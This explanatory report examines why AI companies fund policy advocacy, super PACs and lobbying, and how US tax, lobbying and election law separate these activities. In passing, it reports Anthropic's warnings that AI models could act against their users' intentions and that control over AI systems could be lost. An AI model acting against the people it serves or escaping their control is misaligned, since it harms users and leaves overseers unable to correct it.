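# Why AI developers fund public education and policy advocacy, and how this differs from lobbying and campaign spending

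## What are AI companies buying when they fund public education and advocacy?

AI developers employ lobbyists to influence American politics. Some also finance election committees, and some give to nonprofits that try to shape what the public and politicians think about AI policy. Donors usually call this nonprofit work public education or policy advocacy. The law distinguishes it from lobbying, which aims at particular legislation or official decisions, and from campaign spending, which aims at the result of an election. But one organization often does all three, sometimes through affiliates with other names, so a donation's label is only a weak guide to what the money will pay for.

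Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a new nonprofit that argues for AI safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a further $20 million. Comparing one of these gifts with other uses of $20 million gives a sense of the choices a company has.

### Five uses for $20 million

The money could pay for AI-literacy programs, which train teachers, workers or students to write instructions for a model, check its output and use it in their work. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a US teachers' union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies may gain customers and goodwill when teachers learn to plan lessons with a chatbot, but such a course takes no position on whether states should regulate chatbots.

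Public education on policy is communication meant to inform people about a policy question. It may reach a conclusion, but it does not ask anyone to vote for or against a candidate. One example is Anthropic's *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, which is about the national-security stakes of AI. The company cited it in its July announcement alongside a call for tighter export controls on advanced chips.

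Issue advocacy goes further than public education by arguing for a position on a policy question, still without calling for a candidate's election or defeat. Much of it is advertising. Build American AI, an AI industry-backed nonprofit, planned to spend at least $10 million by the spring of 2026 on advertisements promoting federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Issue advocacy has no clear boundary with public education that reaches a conclusion. Anthropic says its gifts support a "public education and policy mission", a phrase broad enough to cover both.

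The company could also hire lobbyists. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, $20 million would last about two and a half years. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, mainly about export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. In grassroots lobbying, a related activity, an organization urges the public to press their representatives about a particular bill. An issue advertisement that asks people to call a senator about that bill is also grassroots lobbying.

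Finally, money can go toward electing or defeating candidates. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a committee tied to Public First Action put $450,000 behind him in February, after a rival AI group had spent $1.1 million on attacks. By the June primary, which Bores lost, the two AI networks had spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, according to federal campaign-finance records analyzed in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). One of Anthropic's gifts would have covered nearly all of that.

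### The vehicles

A company can do some of this under its own name. It needs another organization for the rest, and its choice determines what the money may fund and who can trace it. Super PACs and corporate PACs are both political action committees, which report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) are sections of the US tax code.

| Vehicle | Who may fund it | What it may do | Who sees the donors |
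| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company itself | The company, from its own funds | Teach, publish, advertise and lobby; it may not give to federal candidates | The public sees federal lobbying totals; most other spending needs no public report |
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Anyone, including companies | Educate, and lobby within limits; it may not take part in candidate campaigns | The tax authority sees large donors; the public generally does not |
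| Social-welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) | Anyone, including companies, without limit | Educate, advertise and lobby freely; it may campaign if that is not its primary activity | Generally nobody outside the group, unless the group or the donor chooses to tell |
| Trade association | Mainly member companies, through dues | Advertise and lobby for an industry; it may campaign if that is not its primary activity | Many publish their members, few the sums each pays |
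| Corporate PAC | A company's employees, through voluntary, capped gifts | Give capped sums to candidates | The public, for all but small gifts |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and nonprofits, without limit; federal contractors may not give | Spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates | The public, though a donor that is itself a nonprofit may not name its own donors |

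Money can pass through two of these in turn. In the second quarter of 2026 Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC, as recorded in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The super PAC had to name Public First Action as the donor. Public First Action did not have to name the people or companies behind the money. The usual term for political spending with undisclosed original donors is dark money, and both sides of the AI dispute have an organization that can supply it. (Anthropic disclosed its own gifts, and barred their use in elections.)

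### The groups

Public First Action describes itself as bipartisan. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead it. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists three super PACs tied to it: Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties.

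Leading the Future, the largest of the AI networks, began in August 2025 as a super PAC with a declared $100 million. Its backers include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives personally. It too has an affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and its nonprofit is Build American AI. In her tracking project at Citation Needed, the writer Molly White describes the network as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. The two networks share a strategist.

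Meta runs its own super PACs and concentrates on state politics. American Technology Excellence Project works across the country, Forge the Future backs Republicans, Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats, and a fourth committee covers California. Meta's total commitment is probably $65 million. An anonymous online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for the national committee and $20 million for the California one. Axios gives $45 million for the national committee and then $65 million for the two partisan ones, which would make $110 million, but its $65 million matches the tracker's total and so probably includes the $45 million.

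### The dispute over preemption

The main policy disagreement between these networks is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 there was no general federal AI law, and several states were writing their own. That spring the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025), the moratorium would have blocked measures such as state laws against discrimination by AI systems, laws protecting minors from manipulation, and transparency requirements. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a moratorium. All but one senator voted to remove it from the bill.

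Leading the Future appeared a few weeks later. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said that their opponents would "erect a patchwork of regulation", slow AI deployment and deny American workers the benefits. The network wants to replace state rules with one national rulebook. The argument has some force for any company that sells one product in fifty states, since it might have to meet fifty sets of requirements or build everything to the strictest. The network also argues that slowing AI in the United States would let China take the lead.

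Public First Action also wants a federal framework, but it opposes preempting state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", as Anthropic put it in its February announcement. Anthropic also noted that no such framework was on the horizon. If Congress overrides state laws first and writes federal rules later, or writes weak ones, the country will have fewer binding rules on AI than before. *Anthropic to donate $20m to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reports that Public First Action also opposed President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI rules.

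Both camps want national rules, but they disagree about how strict those rules must be before they override state laws, and about who bears the risk if Congress does nothing. Meta's committees help friendly candidates win seats in state legislatures, where the company can hope they will prevent the laws that a preemption statute would otherwise have to override. Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026), a hostile account, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that want a blanket ban on state AI laws.

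### How much money

Figures for the networks come from FEC filings, the groups' own announcements and press reports of pledges, and they can differ by tens of millions of dollars. Leading the Future is the clearest case. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (2026) puts the network's receipts from January 2025 through March 2026 at $75.1 million. In mid-April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

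The two affiliated super PACs do not explain the gap, because they had raised only $750,000 from outside donors. The rest of their income was transfers from Leading the Future, so adding up all three committees' receipts would count that money twice. Think Big's income for 2025, for example, was $5.5 million in the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026), and about $5 million of it came from Leading the Future. The remaining gap of roughly $64 million could be unpaid pledges, gifts to Build American AI, money in state committees or donations that arrived in April, but only the network knows the breakdown.

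Public First Action's own figure is even harder to check, because nonprofits do not file donor lists with the FEC. Between Anthropic's two gifts, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. If that is right, about three quarters of the money had come from donors other than Anthropic, and the July gift took the total past $100 million.

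The broadest count of spending by all AI super PACs is $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, a figure that *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes from White's tracker. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and $170 million for cryptocurrency alone. The remaining $80 million is consistent with the tracker's figure but does not independently confirm it, because both come from White.

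| Date | Group | Amount | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec 31, 2025 | Leading the Future | $50.1 million raised during 2025 | FEC filing, via Axios |
| Feb 2026 | Meta's super PACs | $65 million committed, probably in total | Press reports, via Axios |
| Mar 31, 2026 | Leading the Future | $75.1 million raised since January 2025 | FEC filings, via Americans for Financial Reform |
| Apr 2026 | Leading the Future and affiliates | More than $140 million raised | The network's claim, via Axios |
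| Between Feb and July 2026 | Public First Action and its PACs | More than $80 million raised | The group's claim, via Axios |
| Jun 30, 2026 | Public First PAC | $3.4 million raised in the quarter | FEC filing, via Axios |
| Jul 21, 2026 | Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic | The donor's announcement, Anthropic |
| Oct 29, 2026 | Leading the Future and Public First networks | $50.7 million spent on primaries | FEC records, via Sledge |
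| Nov 5, 2026 | All AI super PACs | $79 million spent on federal races | White's tracker, via Stan |
| Nov 5, 2026 | Leading the Future | Just over $20 million left | Press report, via Stan |

Only some of this money comes from companies. Anthropic's $40 million and Meta's commitments do, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC as an individual, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. It is less clear how much of Leading the Future's money is corporate. Stan reports from filings that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group that tallies corporate political spending, attributes $50.1 million of the network's money to corporations. These are very likely the same gifts, listed under the founders' names in one count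 and the firm's in the other. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 2026) put the giving of AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups at over $180 million. That total combines corporate and personal money and includes both opponents and supporters of state regulation.

### Federal lobbying

Companies report their federal lobbying every quarter, so these numbers are more reliable, though there is still some disagreement about them. The table compares five large AI developers in the second quarter of 2026. The right-hand column comes from *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington in First Half of 2026* (2026), a review of the filings by the political-reform group Issue One.

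| Company | April–June 2026, Axios | April–June 2026, Issue One |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.99 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Google | $3.57 million | $5.3 million (for its parent, Alphabet) |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

For Google, this is probably because Issue One added other filings under the parent company's name. Trade associations also lobby. TechNet, which represents technology companies, spent $440,000 in the same quarter.

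Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two organizations evidently count different sets of filings, so their figures should not be combined into one trend.

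Both companies are still spending more on lobbying than they used to. Anthropic first lobbied the federal government in March 2024. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent $1.8 million in 2024, according to Massoglia. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026, including $1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Even so, Anthropic spent less than a tenth as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as it has given Public First Action.

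## What reasons do the companies give?

Anthropic published a post explaining each of its gifts to Public First Action. OpenAI has explained why it gives nothing to such groups, and Meta and the backers of Leading the Future issued statements when they launched their super PACs. All of them were trying to persuade readers, so their statements cannot prove why they acted. Readers can still judge how much of a company's conduct each reason would explain. For example, some of Anthropic's reasons justify speaking up about AI policy but not giving $20 million to another group.

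### Anthropic's case in February 2026

Anthropic first cited the speed of AI progress. Models had gone from simple chatbots in 2023 to agents that complete complex tasks, and the company had repeatedly redesigned a hiring test for software engineers because new models kept beating it. It warned that people could use such models to attack computer systems or, later, to help make weapons, and that the models could act against their users' intentions.

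Anthropic said that the policy decisions of the next few years would affect everything from jobs to the balance of power between nations, and that "the window to get policy right is closing". It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". It wrote that few organizations were mobilizing people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to opposing groups. It also said that AI companies have a responsibility to help the technology serve the public good, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

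The argument from speed is a reason to act soon, but it can support many kinds of action. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, now makes it too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) described a "closing window" for setting safeguards and called for mandatory national rules, under OpenAI's own name. The duty to speak can also support different kinds of action. OpenAI also says AI developers have a responsibility to be open about their policy positions, and concludes that it should argue for its own positions directly.

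The funding gap is the clearest reason in Anthropic's February case for giving to an outside group. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 and said it had $70 million on hand. That money was for congressional races, but in April Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. The company had not mentioned this limit in February, and many news outlets assumed that the money would reach the group's super PACs. The restricted gift could pay for a direct response to Build American AI's issue advertising, but not to a super PAC's attacks on a candidate such as Alex Bores.

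Transformer argued that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action. Because Anthropic seemed to be funding its campaigns, the group looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future. That could attract other donors and reassure politicians who feared losing their seats over AI regulation. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked about the ban on federal contractors contributing to federal elections. The law may therefore have helped determine the form of the gift, though Anthropic did not raise this possibility in either post.

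### From transparency to the power to block a model

By June Anthropic was publicly asking for much more from government. Dario Amodei called that month for "more serious and binding regulation", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He compared the most capable models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and said the government should block or reverse the release of any of them that fail high safety standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that political institutions move far too slowly for this technology. He wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI developers.

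The same month, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a detailed proposal that it drew on for the July announcement. The table compares the policies Anthropic listed with its first gift to those it supported by the time of the second.

| Subject | February 2026 | June and July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Developers of the most powerful models should show the public how they manage risks | Still necessary, but insufficient alone |
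| Verification | No specific proposal | Independent evaluators review companies' risk reports and publish their conclusions |
| Penalties | No specific proposal | Civil penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations |
| Dangerous models | No power to block them | Government can slow or block deployment |
| Main risks | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | The same, plus loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research |
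| State laws | No preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | No preemption unless federal law at least matches the framework, and then only on the matters it covers |
| Foreign rivals | Export controls on AI chips | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against illicit access to models |

The power to block is narrower than Amodei's comparison with drugs suggests. A drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it, whereas the agency in the framework would act after finding a violation, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified evaluator, or an assessment that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also offered lawmakers the option of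 making the agency go to court for each remedy, or of forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk alone.

Anthropic attributed the change to its models' growing abilities. Its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of defenders so they could fix the flaws. The company wrote that governments should start preparing for such models now because they would need time. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, said that several states already required developers to describe their safety practices, but that AI was advancing too fast for disclosure to be enough. This is a plausible reason for the new policies, since publishing a report does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

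It explains the second gift less well. In February Anthropic listed the policies on which Public First Action would work. In July it described its own framework at length but did not say that the group would promote it. Anthropic wrote that the gift was one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". Salience is the weight people give to an issue when they decide how to vote or what to demand of politicians. This explains why a public that already wants more regulation, as the February poll found, needs educating about it. Many people may favor AI rules but never mention them to a representative. On this account, the money is meant to make an existing opinion matter more, which is closer to mobilizing people than to informing them.

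Anthropic also dropped the funding-gap argument in July, without explaining why. By then the argument had become harder to make. Three weeks earlier, when Public First Action announced its $80 million total, Brad Carson said the effort to counter opponents of regulation "is winning", Axios reported. Anthropic was also now saying openly that its money could not influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate, which would have made a comparison with super PACs awkward.

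In February Anthropic had insisted that its policies were not for its own benefit, because they would bring it more scrutiny, and that they were not meant to hold back smaller developers. The framework is consistent with both claims. It covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic itself would face the testing, reporting and penalties. But some of the policies would also help its business. The July post calls for curbs on distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic presents these curbs as a national security measure, and they would also protect its product from copying. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had accused the company of seeking regulatory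 capture through "fear-mongering".

### Why not speak in its own name?

Anthropic has only partly explained why it gave the $40 million to Public First Action instead of spending it on its own advertisements. It said the group has both Republican and Democratic leaders and works across party lines.

Carson gave a fuller reason in June, when he said that every dollar the group raises shows politicians that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". A company that may not give to federal candidates cannot credibly make that promise, but Public First Action can because it has affiliated super PACs, though Anthropic's own money may not pay for their campaigns. The group can also collect money from donors who would not pay for an Anthropic advertisement. Viewers may also trust two former members of Congress more than an AI company asking for rules on AI.

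These advantages would appeal equally to a company that cared only about safety and to one that wanted influence without having its name on every message. The drawback is that the group's leaders decide what the advertisements say, although Anthropic can restrict what the group does with the gift.

### Why OpenAI says it does not give

Lehane raised this drawback in a memo to OpenAI's staff on the day of Anthropic's first announcement, telling them the company would not make similar donations anytime soon. In an interview with CNN's Gold for *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, he said OpenAI does not contribute to political action committees or 501(c)(4)s because it wants to keep control of its political spending. He also thought it important that AI "transcends partisan politics".

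The experience of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports the point about control. He and his wife, Anna, personally gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and the network had said they would give another $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff in June he had no plans to make the second donation. He felt "terrible" that the network kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become a distraction there. In May, he had also said he disagreed with some of its spending decisions. A donation from the company itself would probably have caused more trouble than his personal one did.

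The wish to stay out of partisan politics explains less. It is a good reason not to fund a party or a candidate, but Public First Action and Leading the Future both work with Republicans and Democrats. Lehane could reply that even a bipartisan group makes AI a campaign issue once it attacks candidates, but that would not explain his own contact with Leading the Future. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane "was consulted" when the super PAC was starting up and has no current involvement (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Nor do his reasons account for the more than $100 million that, according to Gold, Brockman and several of OpenAI's largest investors had together given the network by February.

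OpenAI does a good deal of advocacy itself. Semafor reported that in January 2026 Lehane published proposals for midterm candidates of both parties, including free access to basic AI tools and age verification for children. In September he endorsed four California bills, on subjects from AI auditors to chatbots used by children, and admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. He called the approach "reverse federalism," in which states converge on similar safeguards that Congress can later write into national law.

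When a company speaks for itself, outsiders can hold it to what it says and notice when it changes its position. In February, Birnbaum described OpenAI as having lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules. Seven months later it was endorsing some, and Lehane had to explain the change in public. But control over the message also lets a company mix policy with marketing. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described OpenAI's plans for the weeks after the midterms, which combined mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful AI systems with an attempt to rename data centers "AI compute campuses".

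### Meta and Leading the Future

Meta and the backers of Leading the Future say openly that they want to affect elections, so they have less to explain about why they fund super PACs. Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025 to help elect state politicians who "embrace AI development", according to Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reports that one of Meta's reasons was the roughly 1,100 technology bills introduced by state legislators that year, many of which it considered poorly written. Meta also argued that a "growing patchwork" of inconsistent rules threatened American investment and the country's position against China, and it wanted parents to control how their children use apps and AI.

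These reasons explain why Meta concentrates on the states. But the number of bills is weak evidence of a patchwork, because companies only have to comply with the bills that pass. Electing friendly legislators one state at a time is a more direct way to get fewer or lighter rules than to make rules uniform, and getting fewer or lighter rules would also fit Meta's complaint about poor drafting. The point about parents concerns Meta's social-media business at least as much as its AI models.

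Leading the Future set out its aims in an August 2025 launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China to overtake the United States or delay the benefits of AI, and to oppose the people who support them. The network's 501(c)(4)s would develop policy, score legislators' records, organize supporters and run campaigns against "misinformation and anti-innovation narratives". Those campaigns are the closest the statement comes to public education, and the wording implies that the network's opponents are misinforming the public. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz argued for the network by warning that, with the wrong policies, America would risk "ceding the future of AI" and with it economic strength and security.

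The case for one national standard explains why the network prefers Congress to fifty state legislatures, but not how strict the standard should be. A demanding federal law would end the patchwork of state laws just as well as a weak one. The network also promised to oppose laws that "unduly" constrain or delay AI development, so strictness matters to it too, but it did not specify in its launch statement which constraints it would accept. When Build American AI began its campaign that November, its executive director, Nathan Leamer, claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). His claim is compatible with the poll that Anthropic cited, since a person can want AI rules to be both national and stricter.

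Both camps also want America to stay ahead of China. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips, while Leading the Future wants to remove obstacles for American developers, and a government could do both. They disagree over how much safety rules would slow American companies. Leading the Future's launch statement includes no estimate of this and no example of a state law that has delayed a product.

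The argument about innovation is strongest against laws that apply to every business using AI, because many of those businesses could not afford a lawyer for each state. It is weaker against proposals such as Anthropic's framework, which would exempt nearly all of them. Lehane likewise wants frontier safety rules to apply only to a "handful" of well-funded laboratories. He also argues that safeguards help innovation, because people and institutions will not adopt a technology they distrust.

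### Briefings for presidential candidates

In October 2026 Anthropic began to set up an educational program for presidential candidates. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's job advertisement for someone to build a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election. This person would study the likely candidates in both parties and offer them and their advisers "AI policy education" on "equal terms". They would also prepare Anthropic's executives for these conversations and plan for the conventions and the presidential transition. Anthropic wanted every serious candidate to understand the technology "and the case for governing it well".

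So Anthropic speaks in its own name when it can reach its audience directly. A few dozen candidates and advisers will meet with a leading AI company but the public won't, which would explain why Anthropic uses its own staff to reach candidates and an outside group to reach voters. OpenAI also wants to reach these candidates. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that AI would be "*the* issue in 2028", and part of the company's post-election campaign was for people thinking of running.

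The wish to educate candidates does not explain why the same team will also help Anthropic's leaders set political strategy and run the company's political funding program. Equal terms for both parties would keep the briefings from favoring one side, but a candidate who attends may still wonder whether money depends on their answers. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonpartisan group, told Forlini he had not seen such a formal program before. He read it as an attempt at "shaping or staving off government regulation". "Shaping" fits Anthropic's record better, since the company has asked for binding rules on itself. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology-policy advisory firm, saw it as the start of a relationship with whoever occupies the White House in 2029. Anthropic had particular reason to want a good relationship, because the Defense Department had designated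 it a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models.

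## How does US law separate education, lobbying and campaign spending?

Three bodies of US law apply to spending on education, lobbying and campaigns. Tax law sets out what tax-exempt organizations may do and what a company may deduct. Lobbying disclosure law determines who must report their contacts with officials. Election law determines who may pay for campaigning and which donors must be disclosed. Congress wrote these laws at different times for different purposes, so the same activity can be lobbying under one but not another.

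A charity that pays for a television advertisement asking viewers to call their senator and oppose a bill preempting state AI laws must count the cost as lobbying. A company that pays for the same advertisement cannot deduct the cost. Neither has to register as a lobbyist because of the advertisement, since federal disclosure law covers contacts with officials, not appeals to the public. By contrast, a company with registered lobbyists must report a meeting with an under secretary of commerce about chip export controls, but a charity would not count such a meeting as lobbying, because it concerns an agency's decision rather than legislation.

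| Activity | Tax law for charities | Federal lobbying disclosure | Election law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a senator to oppose a bill | Direct lobbying | Lobbying | Not covered |
| Asking an under secretary to tighten export controls | Not lobbying | Lobbying | Not covered |
| Advertising that asks viewers to call a senator about a bill | Grassroots lobbying | Not lobbying | Usually not covered, depending on wording and timing |
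| Publishing a full, factual study that reaches a conclusion | Education | Not lobbying, unless written for use in meetings with officials | Not covered |
| Advertising for a "yes" vote on a state AI initiative | Direct lobbying | Not lobbying | State campaign law |
| Advertising that asks voters to elect a candidate for Congress | Forbidden | Not lobbying | Federal campaign law |

### What charities may do

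A charity must stay out of candidate campaigns and keep its lobbying to an insubstantial part of its activities, but Congress never defined "substantial". Most charities can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a spending test under section 501(h) of the tax code. They may then spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying. A charity with a budget of $1 million could therefore spend $175,000 on lobbying, including up to $43,750 on grassroots lobbying. The allowance reaches $1 million at a budget of $17 million and does not rise after that. This makes a charity poorly suited to a company that wants to spend tens of millions of dollars supporting a bill.

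Treasury regulations define direct and grassroots lobbying for charities that elect the expenditure test. Direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator, or to an official who helps write legislation, that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication to the public that does the same and also includes a call to action. This can be an instruction to contact a legislator, a phone number, a petition, or the name of a legislator who opposes the bill or is undecided. Without a call to action, a charity can usually run an advertisement that attacks a preemption bill by name and not count it as lobbying. The main exception is for mass-media advertising in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill.

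The lobbying rules also exempt "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", which is the legal basis for much of what think tanks do. Despite the name, the work need not be neutral. A charity can publish a study concluding that Congress should reject a bill, and can send it to legislators, if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. It may not distribute the study only to people on one side of the issue or directly urge readers to contact legislators.

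The ban on campaigning by charities is being challenged, so far mainly on behalf of churches. The Trump administration agreed to let two churches discuss candidates without losing their tax exemption, but a Texas judge rejected the deal in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling*, 2026). By September, the Justice Department was telling an appeals court that it largely agreed with the religious groups (Accounting Today, *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case*, 2026). An AI-education charity would be unwise to rely on these challenges, since the arguments are largely about religious speech.

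### The 50% reading

A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but the law is much less clear about how much it may campaign. Lawyers and journalists usually put the limit at just under half of its spending, as Transformer did for Public First Action, but no statute or regulation contains that figure.

*Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, traces the origin of the familiar 49% limit on campaign spending by 501(c)(4) groups. The statute requires these groups to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. A 1959 Treasury regulation loosened that requirement to cover groups that "primarily" promote social welfare, and it excluded candidate campaigns from social welfare. In 1981 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) concluded that a group could therefore do some campaigning, as long as it primarily promoted social welfare.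 The 49% figure comes from a 2015 remark by John Koskinen, then head of the IRS, who described the limit as less than 49% of a group's money.

In 2013 the IRS proposed clearer rules on nonprofits' political activity. Congress then used a rider, a condition attached to its annual spending bills, to forbid the agency from issuing any general guidance on the subject, starting with the 2016 budget. Cautious lawyers leave a margin for error, and Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025) write in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules* that IRS guidance and practice suggest a safe ceiling of 40% of a year's spending.

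Freedom Path, the group in the court case, told the IRS in 2011 that it would not spend money on elections. The *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) of Campaign Legal Center and CREW, which favor stricter disclosure, reports that about 84% of Freedom Path's direct spending in 2012, more than $782,000, paid for advertisements and mailings that supported Senator Orrin Hatch or opposed his challenger. Freedom Path used a much narrower definition of campaigning and arrived at 39%, which would be legal under the 50% reading. Whether the group exceeded that limit therefore depends on which advertisements count as campaigning.

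The IRS denied the exemption, and Freedom Path sued. In September 2025 the court held that the IRS's standards were unconstitutionally vague as applied to this group, both on what counts as campaigning and on how much is too much. But it did not grant the exemption, because neither side had offered a clear test with a sound basis in the law. The parties and outside groups have since proposed several:

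- Freedom Path argues that advocacy for candidates is itself a form of social welfare, so a 501(c)(4) could do nothing else. Failing that, it wants the 49% limit.
- The IRS argues that campaigning may be only an insubstantial part of a group's activities. It puts this well below 49% but will not name a number.
- Campaign Legal Center and CREW argue that "exclusively" means solely, so the limit is zero.

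The best argument for letting 501(c)(4) groups spend up to nearly half their money on campaigns comes from section 527 of the tax code, which requires political organizations, including super PACs, to operate "primarily" to influence elections. If a group can have only one primary purpose, a group that spends 30% of its money on campaigns is not a political organization, and it would be odd if it could not be a 501(c)(4) either. Campaign Legal Center and CREW reply that such a group can move its campaigning into a separate political organization, which must name its donors. On their view, only groups that want to campaign on a large scale without disclosing their donors need the 49% rule.

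The text of the statute favors a stricter limit, and one appeals court has adopted one. Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Haynes (2024) noted that Congress used the phrase "operated exclusively" for both charities and 501(c)(4)s, and saw little sense in reading it differently for each. Under that reading, a 501(c)(4) loses its exemption if it has even one substantial purpose outside social welfare. The case was about a health-care network, not politics, and the court thought the network would have lost under the looser test too. The law firm Elias Law Group says it is an open question whether the IRS will now apply the stricter standard to other groups in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states the Fifth Circuit covers.

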